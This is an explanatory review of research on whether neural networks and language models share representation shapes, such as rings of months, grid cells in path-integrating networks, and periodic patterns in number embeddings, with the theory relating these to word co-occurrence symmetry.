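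Researchers disagree even about the general method networks use. McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and co-workers trained networks on rearrangements under the same conditions and found a method based on cosets instead of matrix multiplication. McCracken and colleagues see this as support for their theory, since exact cosets are a special case of approximate cosets. They conjecture that networks learn circuits based on approximate cosets for every group, but they have not tested groups between modular addition and full sets of rearrangements. The disagreement shows how hard it is to determine which algorithm a network uses, even when researchers can examine every weight.

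### Fixed points in recurrent networks

Recurrent networks offer another way to compare shape across designs. They process input one step at a time, combining each new input with their current state to produce the next state. A fixed point is a state that stays the same, or nearly the same, while the input is constant. Nearby states move towards a fixed point if it is stable, and away from it in at least one direction if it is unstable.

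In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained networks on three tasks. They used every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of regularisation, which discourages large weights, for a total of 96 configurations. They trained each configuration with 30 seeds, giving 2,880 networks per task, but excluded one configuration type that failed to learn the second task from that task's results.

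The study measured similarity between networks in two ways. The geometric measure, SVCCA, finds linear transformations that make the activations of two networks match as closely as possible. The topological measure compares the networks' fixed points and the routes between them, regardless of their exact positions.

| Task | Geometry | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| Remember three binary values | differs by architecture and activation function | very similar in all designs |
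| Produce a wave of a requested frequency | differs by architecture and activation function | no systematic difference |
| Add up one of two noisy signals | differs by architecture and activation function | little difference by architecture, but differs by activation function |

In the memory task, the network has to report the latest value, +1 or −1, from each of three input channels. A typical network stores the 2³ = 8 possible combinations as stable fixed points at the corners of a rough cube. Unstable fixed points between them direct the state to the correct corner. To draw this as a graph, the team started the network 100 times near each fixed point and recorded where it went.

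Before two graphs were compared, their fixed points were ordered by the outputs they produce, so the fixed point for (+1, −1, +1) in one network was compared with the fixed point for the same output in another. This is better evidence than matching Betti numbers, because it shows that the structure recurs and that its corresponding points produce the same outputs.

Still, the task makes some of this agreement unavoidable, since a network that must hold eight different memories needs at least eight lasting states. The routes between these states are more informative because their number can vary. Eight states can be connected by as few as seven routes, whereas arranging them as the corners of a cube, with a route along each edge, gives twelve.

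The comparison also left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points, because the method can only compare networks that have the same number. The excluded networks were under 10 per cent of the population, but they are the most likely to have a different topology, so the published agreement is somewhat too high.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also found that on the third task, trained and untrained networks with the same activation function could be more similar under SVCCA, the geometric measure, than two trained networks with different activation functions. SVCCA was therefore partly detecting the design of the networks rather than what they had learned. The fixed points better indicated what the networks had in common, although they too varied with the activation function on that task.

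### The grid-cell dispute

Grid cells are neurons in the brains of mammals that fire when the animal is near any point of a triangular lattice. Grid cells whose lattices have the same spacing and orientation form a module. The module's combined activity lies on a torus, because the module returns to the same state when the animal moves one full spacing in either of two directions.

Several groups reported that recurrent networks develop similar units when they learn path integration (tracking position from speed and direction alone). Sorscher, Mel and colleagues state in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that networks trained on this task develop hexagonal grid cells if their activations cannot be negative. If so, this would be a case of universality, since brains and artificial networks would have developed the same solution.

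Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how robust the result is by training more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, activation functions, training methods and output formats, among other choices. A network passed the navigation test if it estimated its position to within 10 cm in a square arena 2.2 metres across. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above 0.8 on a measure of lattice-like firing. Most networks passed the navigation test, but few met even this generous standard for grid cells.

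Whether grid cells appeared depended most on the output format. Networks trained to output their position as coordinates, or as simple bumps of activity centred on different places, did not develop them. Grid cells appeared when the target was a difference of softmaxes, a particular kind of bump with a ring of reduced activity around it.

The reason is mathematical. Researchers can break down a spatial pattern into waves, where k is the number of waves in a given distance. For a bump of width σ₁ and strength α₁, with a surround of width σ₂ and strength α₂, the strength of each wave is

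α₁σ₁ exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − α₂σ₂ exp(−σ₂²k²/2).

Without the surround, the second term disappears and the expression is largest at k = 0, which corresponds to uniform activity. With a suitable surround, it is largest at a nonzero k, so the target favours a repeating pattern with a particular spacing. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that the width of the target set the spacing of the grid. Their networks almost always developed only one spacing, while animals have several.

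Even a suitable surround did not guarantee grid cells. In a dense search of 1,086 runs with a closely related target, only one run matched the results of the difference of softmaxes, and two runs with the same settings but different seeds did not. When the researchers gave the targets varied widths and several bumps each, as in real place cells, the networks navigated just as well but developed no grid cells. In the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), Fiete says that when the output requirements are relaxed, networks usually develop no grid cells "even though they still solve the path integration task".

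For the 11,000 networks, the team concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced grid cells, which should have made grid cells more common than in a random sample of possible designs. The proportion of networks that developed them is therefore not an estimate of how often they occur in general.

In their 2022 reply, *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher and colleagues argue that these results agree with their theory, because grid cells appear exactly when it predicts them. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues respond that the theory concerns the training targets, not navigation. Networks that receive no information about movement can develop grid-like units when trained on the same targets.

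Schaeffer's team also tested specific points in the reply, which had presented grid cells as robust to changes in target width but covered only widths of 11 to 13 cm. The team found that grid cells were highly sensitive to width over a range of 8 to 20 cm, even with networks enlarged from 1,024 to 4,096 units. New code from the other group had produced square lattices from simple bumps, but the lattices disappeared when Schaeffer's team reduced dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. Contrary to the theory, non-negative activations produced both square and hexagonal lattices in the same networks.

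Both sides accept that the choice of target affects whether grid cells appear. They disagree about how reliably the theory predicts grid cells and whether it is fair to say that navigation produces them. Their agreement matters more for generalisation, because it means that learning to navigate is not enough to make grid cells recur.

But these experiments scored single units and did not measure the topology of the whole population. Networks without grid cells could still share a simpler structure, such as a two-dimensional sheet that represents position in the arena. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete themselves expect broad, low-dimensional representations to be more predictable than the behaviour of individual units.

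### From small networks to large ones

Small tasks are particularly useful for finding what causes a structure. Concatenating embeddings instead of adding them changes the first-layer shape from a disc to a torus, and changing the target of a navigation network can remove its grid cells. Repeating the training many times also helps reveal exceptions. If a structure appears in all of 100 independent runs, it probably fails to appear in less than 3 per cent of runs with the same design and settings.

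That figure is not evidence about large language models. Researchers chose modular addition partly because its answers form a circle, so results on it cannot show how often circles appear in tasks with less obvious structure. The small networks also learn a single task from a complete, noise-free set of questions, often with weight decay strong enough to remove parts they do not need. A language model learns many tasks at once from uneven text, and a circle that would help with one task may compete with features that help with others. Chughtai and colleagues did not test whether their findings extend to larger models doing practical tasks. Estimating how often these shapes occur in large models requires measuring those models directly.

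## Circular and periodic structures in pretrained language models

Days and months make up a tiny share of the ordinary text that language models learn to predict, so circular representations are harder to foresee in these models than in a network trained only on modular addition. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched two language models for such structures without choosing the concepts in advance, and found days of the week and months arranged in circles in both. Other researchers have since examined dates, times, colours and numbers in a wider range of models.

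### Rings of weekdays and months

Much research on language models assumes that each concept has a single direction in activation space. Engels and colleagues asked whether some concepts need two or more dimensions. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation splits it into two coordinates that are either statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or never active together, like two breeds of dog. A ring is irreducible because, under any rotation, knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other, and no straight line runs through most of its points.

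To find candidates, the team used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An autoencoder tends to cover a ring with many similar directions, so the team clustered similar directions. They then rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time and plotted the principal components.

About 25,000 directions in layer 7 of GPT-2 small were sorted into 1,000 clusters, and roughly 500 of the clusters were inspected by hand. One cluster showed the weekdays in order around a ring, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. On a score that combines the two tests of irreducibility, these clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively out of 1,000. A different way of combining the tests ranked the months 105th, so the scores help narrow the search, but the plots still need to be inspected.

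In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 of 2,700 clusters and again found features for the days of the week and the months. "Weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. They did not find a feature for years or any other clearly irreducible feature.

The order of the points is the strongest part of this evidence because the search did not use it. Twelve months can be arranged around a ring in 19,958,400 different orders, so chance cannot explain why the months appear in calendar order in both models, even in a search through thousands of plots. The structure therefore recurs with the same meaning in two models that differ in size, design and training data.

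The rings usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first component measures intensity, and the ring widens as intensity grows, so the cluster is closer to a cone. A cone that includes its tip has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), so persistent homology could miss the loop unless the analyst first removed weak activations or scaled all the vectors to the same length.

Engels and colleagues also looked for rings in the activations from prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the activations at the starting day or month formed a ring in the top two principal components at many but not all layers.

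| Model | Weekday questions correct (of 49) | Month questions correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 small | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has both rings but does about as well as guessing, which would give 7 and 12 correct answers. A model can therefore have a structure that seems suited to a calculation without being able to do that calculation.

The circle for the answer was harder to find, because the main principal components at the last word of the prompt did not show it. The researchers then subtracted everything that a regression could attribute to the starting day or to the number of days separately. After this, the answers formed a clear circle, in order, in layer 25 of Mistral. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) uses weekdays in natural text to examine the separate question of whether a model also uses the arcs between the days.

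### Bent loops and stretched curves

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines more exactly what it means for activations to have the shape of a concept. It treats a concept as a set of values with distances between them. The days of the year, for example, form a circle on which 31 December is one day from 1 January. If the set of values is closed and bounded, and a model continuously assigns each value its own direction, the directions must form a shape with the same topology as the concept. A circle of values gives a loop, and an interval gives a curve with two ends.

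The loop need not be round. Modell and colleagues plotted Mistral's representations of weekdays and months in three dimensions instead of two, and the rings bent noticeably through the third. They also found considerably bent loops for dates and colour names in a text-embedding model from OpenAI.

They then tested whether distances along each shape match distances in the concept. The match is close for dates, with a correlation of 0.97. The years in GPT-2 are almost perfectly ordered, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years are further apart than early ones. A logarithmic scale that counts back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, fits much better, with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

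A model that spaced the years evenly would have the same Betti numbers as GPT-2, so comparing their topology would miss the difference in how they represent time.

Researchers can also disagree about the topology of the same activations. Engels and colleagues describe the representations of years as circular, while Modell and colleagues treat them as a curve from 1900 to 1999. Which description fits depends on whether the gap between the curve's two ends counts as a break, and that depends on the choice of scale.

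The choice of inputs can also create a loop. For the colour experiment, Modell and colleagues removed the names of very bright colours and colours with low saturation, ambiguous names, and some outliers. Greys have no clear hue and would probably fall between the saturated colours, so including them might turn the loop into a filled disc. The loop therefore describes only saturated colours.

### Dates, times and durations in three model families

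The circular representations of weekdays came from a handful of models. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) compared more models by fitting the same list of candidate shapes to each. Its prompts describe three people and ask a question about them, such as who took a bus first, given the date each person took one.

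The method has three steps. The researcher picks a shape, such as a circle, and calculates how far apart the labels should be on it. A linear map then projects the activations so that their distances match the ideal ones as closely as possible. Finally, the researcher measures the mismatch, called stress, on activations that played no part in the fitting:

S = Σ (projected distance − ideal distance)² / Σ (ideal distance)².

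The team reports −log S, so a higher score means a better fit. They tried seven shapes, including lines, semicircles, circles and separate clusters, in instruction-tuned versions of Llama (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (3 billion) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). They also tested the base versions of the three smallest models. The table gives the best shape's score for the instruction-tuned versions of those three models, with the shuffled-label score in brackets.

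| Concept | Best shape | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the year | circle | 1.93 (1.00) | 2.93 (0.86) | 2.37 (0.81) |
| Duration | logarithmic line | 3.00 (0.51) | 2.60 (0.52) | 2.50 (0.45) |
| Frequency of an event | logarithmic line | 3.41 (0.52) | 3.65 (0.50) | 3.71 (0.24) |
| Historical event, 1900–2000 | semicircle | 1.97 (0.72) | 1.54 (0.74) | 1.65 (0.48) |
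| Time of day | circle (semicircle in Gemma) | 1.21 (0.99) | 1.04 (0.98) | 1.15 (0.68) |

Dates, durations and frequencies each have the same best-fitting shape in all three model families, and each fits far better than with shuffled labels. The 8-billion and 70-billion Llama models also show the same pattern for dates. The date results are the broadest evidence across model families for a circle tied to a calendar concept. The evidence for the logarithmic lines is weaker because the test phrases ("3 days", "3 weeks", "3 months") are themselves spaced roughly logarithmically, as Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge.

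The shape that ranks first can still describe the data poorly, as it does for time of day. At the end of the prompt in Qwen, a circle ranks first but scores barely better than the shuffled-label baseline. The researchers conclude that there is no well-organised structure at that position, although they found a clear circle at the word that gives the time. They suggest that the two times in each prompt may interfere with each other.

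A fitted circle is weaker evidence than a ring that appears in an unsupervised plot. If seven weekdays have seven distinct average activations in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a linear map can usually place those averages on a circle in any of the 360 possible orders. The same problem affects any concept with few values. For a prompt about which person left for vacation in a cold month, the only classes were warm and cold, and nearly every candidate shape received an identical score. Dates are a much better test. With 365 dates and at most 500 activations per search, many held-out dates never occurred in the fitting data, and the map still placed them near their calendar neighbours.

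Different shapes also get similar scores. For dates in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the circle scored 2.21 and the semicircle 2.04. In ordinary cross-validation, the best shape was often statistically indistinguishable from the next two or three. The team separated them by resampling the data 500 times, but the resamples are not independent, so small differences look more certain than they are.

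The structure found depends on the token position and the question in the prompt, as well as on the model. With the same sentences about dates, Llama 3.2 3B's representations at the end of the prompt formed a circle when the question was who acted first, and separate clusters when it was who acted in spring. A researcher who used the first prompt in one model and the second in another could wrongly conclude that the models represent dates differently.

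Instruction tuning usually left the best-scoring shape unchanged, but the exceptions included historical events in Gemma and Llama. In the base versions, a circle scored slightly higher than a semicircle in Gemma (0.84 against 0.83) and clearly higher in Llama (0.88 against 0.67). All these scores are low, so the change between a semicircle, which has no loop, and a circle, which has one, may reflect a poor fit to either shape.

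As with GPT-2, a clear circular structure did not guarantee correct answers. Only the instruction-tuned Llama models answered the questions better than chance, although the circles of dates in Qwen and Gemma were equally clear.

### Colour in ten languages

All of the prompts above are in English. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) tested colour descriptions in up to ten languages, including Chinese, Korean, Polish and Swedish. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, two versions of Gemma 2, and PaliGemma 2, which was also trained on images.

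They asked whether a model's pattern of similarities between colours matches human perception, and whether it is the same in different languages. They represented human perception with CIE-LAB, a standard colour space in which distance approximates how different two colours look. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, compares two tables of pairwise similarities and equals 1 when they match exactly.

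The match with perception was weak (0.0 to 0.2), and agreement between languages was higher (0.15 to 0.7). Both tended to peak in the early or middle layers and fall towards the output. The match with perception was higher and lasted longer for Munsell chips, a standard set of colour samples, than for names that people had invented or chosen freely.

This is compatible with the colour loop in OpenAI's embedding model. Modell and colleagues kept only strong colours and three principal components, whereas Loyola and colleagues compared all the distances between colours of every lightness and saturation. A model could have a clear loop of hues and still score poorly on the distance comparison. A high score between two languages also does not prove that either has a loop.

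The agreement between languages is also between two sets of words within one model. The same trend appears in Llama and Mistral, but this does not show that the two models arrange colours alike. Some of the early agreement may come from shared spelling, since the Portuguese data include "navy" and many colour names are loanwords.

Linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on activations, classified colours with 96.7 per cent accuracy in the layers that best matched human perception. The activations therefore contain the information needed to name a colour category, even though their overall arrangement of colours barely resembles human perception.

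| Structure | Where researchers found it | Inputs | Where it was absent or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of weekdays or months (Engels and colleagues) | GPT-2 small, layer 7; Mistral 7B, layer 8 and many others; Llama 3 8B, many layers | English text and arithmetic prompts | some layers; the answer's ring is hidden in ordinary plots |
| Years, as a ring or an open curve (Engels and colleagues; Modell and colleagues) | GPT-2 small, layer 7 | English text | a search of Mistral 7B, layer 8 |
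| Loop of dates (Modell and colleagues; Tiblias and colleagues) | OpenAI embeddings; Llama, Qwen and Gemma, best layer of each | English dates and questions | replaced by clusters when the question is about seasons |
| Loop of times of day (Tiblias and colleagues) | Llama, Qwen and Gemma, at the time itself | English questions | the end of the prompt |
| Loop of colours (Modell and colleagues) | OpenAI embeddings | English names of strong colours | not tested as a loop in other languages |

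### Periodic spikes in number embeddings

Number embeddings can be compared across more models, because almost every language model has a vector for each short number. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, each of which is a single token in Llama 3.

They looked for repeating patterns with a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the embeddings vary at each frequency. If e(n) is the embedding of n and there are N numbers, the component at frequency ν is

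F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn),

and its squared length is the power at that frequency. A spike at period 10 means that the power at ν = 1/10 stands out from its neighbours, so the embeddings vary partly with the last digit. A spike at period 2 reflects the difference between odd and even numbers.

The team found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined that was trained on natural language. These included transformers from GPT-2 to Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, as well as Mamba (a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running state) and xLSTM (a recurrent network). The spikes also appeared in GloVe and FastText, older methods that give each word one fixed vector.

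The same periods appeared even without a model, when each number's embedding was replaced with the number's frequency in the training text. People probably write round numbers more often than others, which would be enough to produce a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. A spike shared by two architectures may therefore show only that both have learned how common each number is.

### Why a spike is not enough

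Fu and colleagues compared the spikes with a stricter test of whether a linear probe can read a number's remainder from its embedding. They call agreement on the spikes "spectral convergence" and agreement on separable remainders "geometric convergence". Their main theorem concerns Φ, the total power at frequencies 1/T, 2/T and so on up to (T − 1)/T. A probe for the remainder after division by T can succeed only if Φ is above zero, but no value of Φ guarantees success.

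The first half follows from averages. If Φ is zero, the average embedding is the same for every remainder, so a probe fitted by logistic regression, like theirs, cannot learn to distinguish the remainders. The theorem is stated for every linear probe, which is slightly too strong. If the embeddings of three even numbers were −1, −1 and 2 and those of three odd numbers were 1, 1 and −2, both averages would be zero, but a cut at zero would classify four of the six correctly.

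For the second half, the researchers construct one-dimensional embeddings of the form

e(n) = A × (remainder of n) + B × (number of complete blocks of T before n).

For the numbers 0 to 24 with T = 5 and A = 1, setting B = 0.01 puts the multiples of five between 0 and 0.04, the numbers with remainder 1 between 1 and 1.04, and so on. Four cuts then separate the five groups perfectly. If B = 5, then e(n) = n, and the remainders repeat along the line as 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 0, 1 and so on. A linear classifier can divide the line into at most five intervals, so it classifies at most 9 of the 25 numbers correctly. But Φ is 50 in both cases, because the average positions of the five groups are equally far apart.

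The second case also shows a gap between the theorem and the experiments. A plain number line has power at period 5 but no visible spike, since neighbouring frequencies have similar power. An example with random noise is closer to the experiments. Suppose each of 1,000 numbers has one coordinate, equal to 0.2 for even numbers and −0.2 for odd ones, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The power at period 2 would average about 41 times the level at other frequencies, but the best threshold would classify only 58 per cent of the numbers correctly as odd or even. The spike is tall because the transform combines all 1,000 numbers, whereas a probe has to classify each number separately.

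### The same spikes in different architectures

To test which systems meet the stricter standard, Fu and colleagues trained models of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They measured probes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance and 100 for perfect classification:

κ = 100 × (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

For the last digit, where T = 10, a kappa of 85 means about 87 per cent accuracy. The table includes Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, which replace attention with a running state, and an LSTM, which is an older recurrent design. Muon and AdamW are optimisers, the rules that adjust the weights during training.

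| System | Kappa for the last digit, Muon | Kappa for the last digit, AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM, 12 layers | – | near 0 |

Word2vec and PPMI, two classical word-embedding methods trained on the same text, scored 29.3 and 27.1. All these systems had spectral spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its remainder classes overlapped almost completely because the periodic signal lay in directions where numbers with the same last digit differed greatly. The LSTM and the transformer had therefore learned the same structure by the spectral measure, although the probe could separate last digits only in the transformer.

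Topological comparisons carry the same risk, because architectures can agree on an easily satisfied measure but differ on a stricter one. Fu and colleagues leave open whether the rings formed by weekdays and months show the same gap.

Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference, but adding residual connections, the shortcuts that ResNet also has, raised kappa to 39 for the last digit and 85 for telling odd numbers from even ones. The original result is therefore not a general limit of recurrent networks. The original LSTM also lacked the normalisation steps of the other models and had fewer parameters outside its embeddings, so its failure may be due more to the difficulty of training a deep LSTM without these aids than to recurrence.

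The choice of optimiser changed kappa by up to 13 points. Muon was better for the transformer and Gated DeltaNet, while AdamW was slightly better for Mamba-2. If two papers used different optimisers, a difference they report between architectures could therefore be partly due to training.

A low kappa means that a class is not linearly separable, and does not prove that the embedding lacks the information. The transformer's kappa was 96.1 for odd and even numbers and 85.4 for the last digit, but only 63.5 for the remainder after division by 5. The last digit determines this remainder, so the information must be present. A linear probe may fail to extract it because it has to put numbers ending in 3 and 8 into one class, and these digits are on opposite sides if the ten digits lie in order on a circle.

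Probes of large pretrained models, from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, predicted remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly but stayed near chance for 3, 7 and 9. The structure that recurs across these models is therefore tied to base 10.

### Training text and tokenisers

The team next kept the transformer and the Muon optimiser fixed and either removed particular kinds of information from the training text or blocked the model's access to it. The spikes still appeared in every case.

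| Change | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8, 2 or 1 numbers visible together | 77.2, 53.0, 45.0 |
| Context of 64, 8, 4 or 2 tokens | 72.0, 51.7, 47.4, 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped with those from another sequence | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | chance |

The two measures differ most clearly in the last row, where randomly replaced numbers have no relation to the surrounding words or to each other, but their frequencies alone still produce the spikes. To separate the remainders, the model needs to learn which words and numbers occur together. No single source of information accounts for the full score, since a model never given two numbers together still reaches 45.0.

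Models trained only on addition gave a different result, which depended on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. The tokeniser splits numbers of up to nine digits into groups of up to three digits. To add 123,456 and 700,800, the model has to produce the last group, 256, from 456 + 800 = 1,256. This is addition modulo 1,000, with a carry into the next group. Under both optimisers, the models developed the same spikes, and probes for 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect.

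When every number and every sum had at most three digits, each fitted into one token and the model never had to discard a carry. The spikes then varied with the optimiser and the random seed, and the probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, the model trained with one seed eventually generalised to new sums, while the model trained with the other never did. Two seeds per optimiser are too few to estimate how often the outcome varies.

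Finally, Fu and colleagues varied the number base. After training on six-digit addition in base 10, probes perfectly recovered remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, they did the same for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance. They attribute this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which the task splits into smaller ones in base 10 or 15 but not in base 16, because 16 is a power of two.

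## Theoretical reasons for shapes to recur or to differ

In several language models, the representations of the months form a ring, and systems with designs as different as Llama, Mamba and older word-embedding methods share periodic patterns in their number embeddings. These systems all learned from similar text, and Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that the text determines the shape. Their proof covers simple word-embedding models, and they compare its predictions with a language model. Separate theoretical work on how each network design can change a shape gives reasons for shapes to differ.

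### From word counts to a ring

Word-embedding models such as word2vec learn their vectors only from how often words appear near each other. Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the frequency with which words i and j appear close together. For unrelated words, P_ij equals P_i × P_j. The normalised co-occurrence

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

is zero for unrelated words and positive for words that appear together more often than chance would produce. Earlier work by Karkada and co-workers showed that word2vec approximately learns vectors whose inner products reproduce the table M. The principal components of these vectors are the eigenvectors of M, which are patterns that M rescales without otherwise changing. The size of each component is the square root of its eigenvalue, the factor by which M rescales it.

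If the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them, January and February have the same value as July and August, or December and January. Karkada and colleagues call this property translation symmetry. C(d) denotes the value for months d apart. Each row of the table is then the row above shifted one place, with the last entry moving to the front, which makes the table a circulant matrix.

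The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves. Number the months from 0 to 11 and take the wave cos(30°nm), which completes n cycles in a year. Multiplying it by the table gives, at month m,

Σ C(d) cos(30°n(m + d)) = cos(30°nm) × Σ C(d) cos(30°nd),

where d runs over the twelve intervals. The sine terms cancel because C is the same forwards and backwards. The result is the original wave multiplied by a fixed number, its eigenvalue λ_n. A sine wave with the same n has the same eigenvalue, so the two together give month m the coordinates (cos 30°nm, sin 30°nm), apart from a scale factor. For n = 1, the months lie evenly around a circle in calendar order.

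### Two amplitudes for twelve months

Karkada and colleagues found that the co-occurrence of months falls roughly exponentially with the interval. As an illustration, suppose it falls by half with each month, and add the contributions from going round the year in both directions. The eigenvalues are then

λ_n = (1 − q²) / (1 − 2q cos(30°n) + q²), with q = ½.

This gives λ₁ = 1.953 and λ₂ = 1.000. The radius of each ring is √(λ_n/6), so the ring that completes one cycle a year has a radius of 0.571, and the ring that completes two has a radius of 0.408. The first radius is 1.40 times the second, and the remaining waves have smaller amplitudes.

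A plot of the top two components therefore shows a circle. The third component adds a wave with two cycles a year, which bends the circle into a saddle. This explains the bend that Modell and colleagues saw when they plotted Mistral's months in three dimensions.

The extra waves also make the loop harder to detect with persistent homology. In the plane of the first two components, the loop disappears at 3.3 times the distance at which it appears, as for any twelve evenly spaced points on a circle. With all the waves included, the distance between months d apart is √(2(C(0) − C(d))). The loop then appears at 1.000, the distance between neighbouring months, and disappears at 1.367, the distance between months four apart, so the ratio is only 1.4. If co-occurrence fell by a fifth, rather than a half, with each month of separation, the ratio would be 1.6. Two texts with the same symmetry can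 therefore produce rings with the months in the same order but different persistence diagrams.

### Comparison with trained models

Karkada and colleagues built word embeddings from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The table for the months was close to circulant, and the exponential fitted well except on the diagonal, which compares each month with itself. The embeddings formed the predicted ring. They left "May" out of the calculation of the components because the word is usually a verb.

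The proof assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but in the Wikipedia data about half are negative. The researchers say this is why their predictions of the waves' absolute sizes are usually wrong, although the predicted frequencies and relative sizes still match.

In Gemma 2 2B, the months also formed a ring after the prompt "The month of the year is". When the input was only the name of a month, "May" was out of place in every layer. With the longer prompt, its position improved from layer to layer, which could not happen in a model with one fixed vector per word.

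Years do not wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve for them. How open it looks in two dimensions depends on how quickly co-occurrence falls as years get further apart. If it falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 50 years, the two ends of the curve for 1900 to 1999 are 90 per cent of its width apart. If it falls that much every five years, the ends are only 28 per cent of the width apart, and the curve looks almost closed. Even then, the first and last years are further apart in the full space than any other pair. This may be why Engels and colleagues described GPT-2's years as circular while Modell and colleagues treated them as an open curve.

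The symmetry is only approximate for calendar years. The Wikipedia curve has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss them. GPT-2 spaces the years unevenly, which departs further from the symmetry. In Gemma, years with the same final digits have similar representations because each digit is a separate token.

Karkada and colleagues also tested a two-dimensional case, the 48 contiguous US states. If co-occurrence depends on distance, the leading components should vary slowly across the map. They did in the word embeddings and in the text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma. They also did in Gemma 2 2B, but only after the team removed a component that mainly separated one-token names from two-token names such as "New York".

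The comparisons with larger models are mostly visual, and both models belong to the Gemma family. These comparisons support the idea that the theory extends beyond word embeddings, but provide little evidence about differences between architectures.

### The removed-sentences test

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the ring of months depends on how often months appear together. They describe the test as removing all sentences that contain two months, but in practice they edited the co-occurrence table, setting every month–month entry to the value for unrelated words and leaving the rest unchanged. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a ring in the right order. The similarities between the month vectors closely matched the original entries, even though the model was never given them.

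The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". The researchers model this with a latent variable, a hidden quantity that influences which words appear. Here it is the time of year, t. Each word i has a season t_i at which it is most common, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − t_i)),

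where g is largest at zero and falls off in both directions. Averaged over the year, the co-occurrence of two words depends only on the difference between their seasons. The whole seasonal vocabulary therefore has a circulant table, and the months are just twelve of its rows.

The seasonal eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words. With 1,200 such words spread evenly over the year, they are about 100 times as large as with the twelve months alone. Removing the month–month entries changes only 144 numbers, however large the vocabulary is, so it barely affects the leading waves. This holds only if the number of dimensions is limited, because an embedding large enough to reproduce the edited table exactly would also reproduce the missing entries.

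Two smaller experiments support the explanation. When the team used only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without the month–month entries, the embeddings recovered the order of the months. When the team used the words "one" to "seventeen" instead, the embeddings did not recover it.

This is a reason to expect the ring in models trained on different collections of text, as long as enough of the vocabulary in each collection varies in use with the seasons. The collections need not contain the same sentences about months.

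### Other symmetries

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument from shifts along a line or circle to any finite group and to continuous groups such as rotations in space. If co-occurrence stays the same when an operation in the group acts on both words, the coordinates of the embeddings come from the group's irreducible representations. Chughtai and colleagues found the same families of matrices in networks trained to combine group operations. The word embeddings are learned without such a task, and the symmetry is a property of the text.

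Storan and colleagues used 17 million words of Wikipedia for the months. The two leading eigenvalues were 2.17 and 1.59, and the next two were 0.88 and 0.76. Perfect symmetry would make the two values in each pair equal, so the ring is slightly elliptical. When each pair is averaged, the first amplitude is 1.51 times the second, compared with 1.40 in the worked example. A fall of 42 per cent per month would give the measured ratio.

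Their second case is the 24 major and minor triads (three-note chords) in 371 chorales by Bach. Transposition moves every chord by the same number of semitones, and inversion exchanges major and minor chords. If both leave the co-occurrence statistics unchanged, the theory predicts a ring of major chords and a ring of minor chords with the same radius and centre. The symmetry accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in the co-occurrence table, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords accounted for nearly as much.

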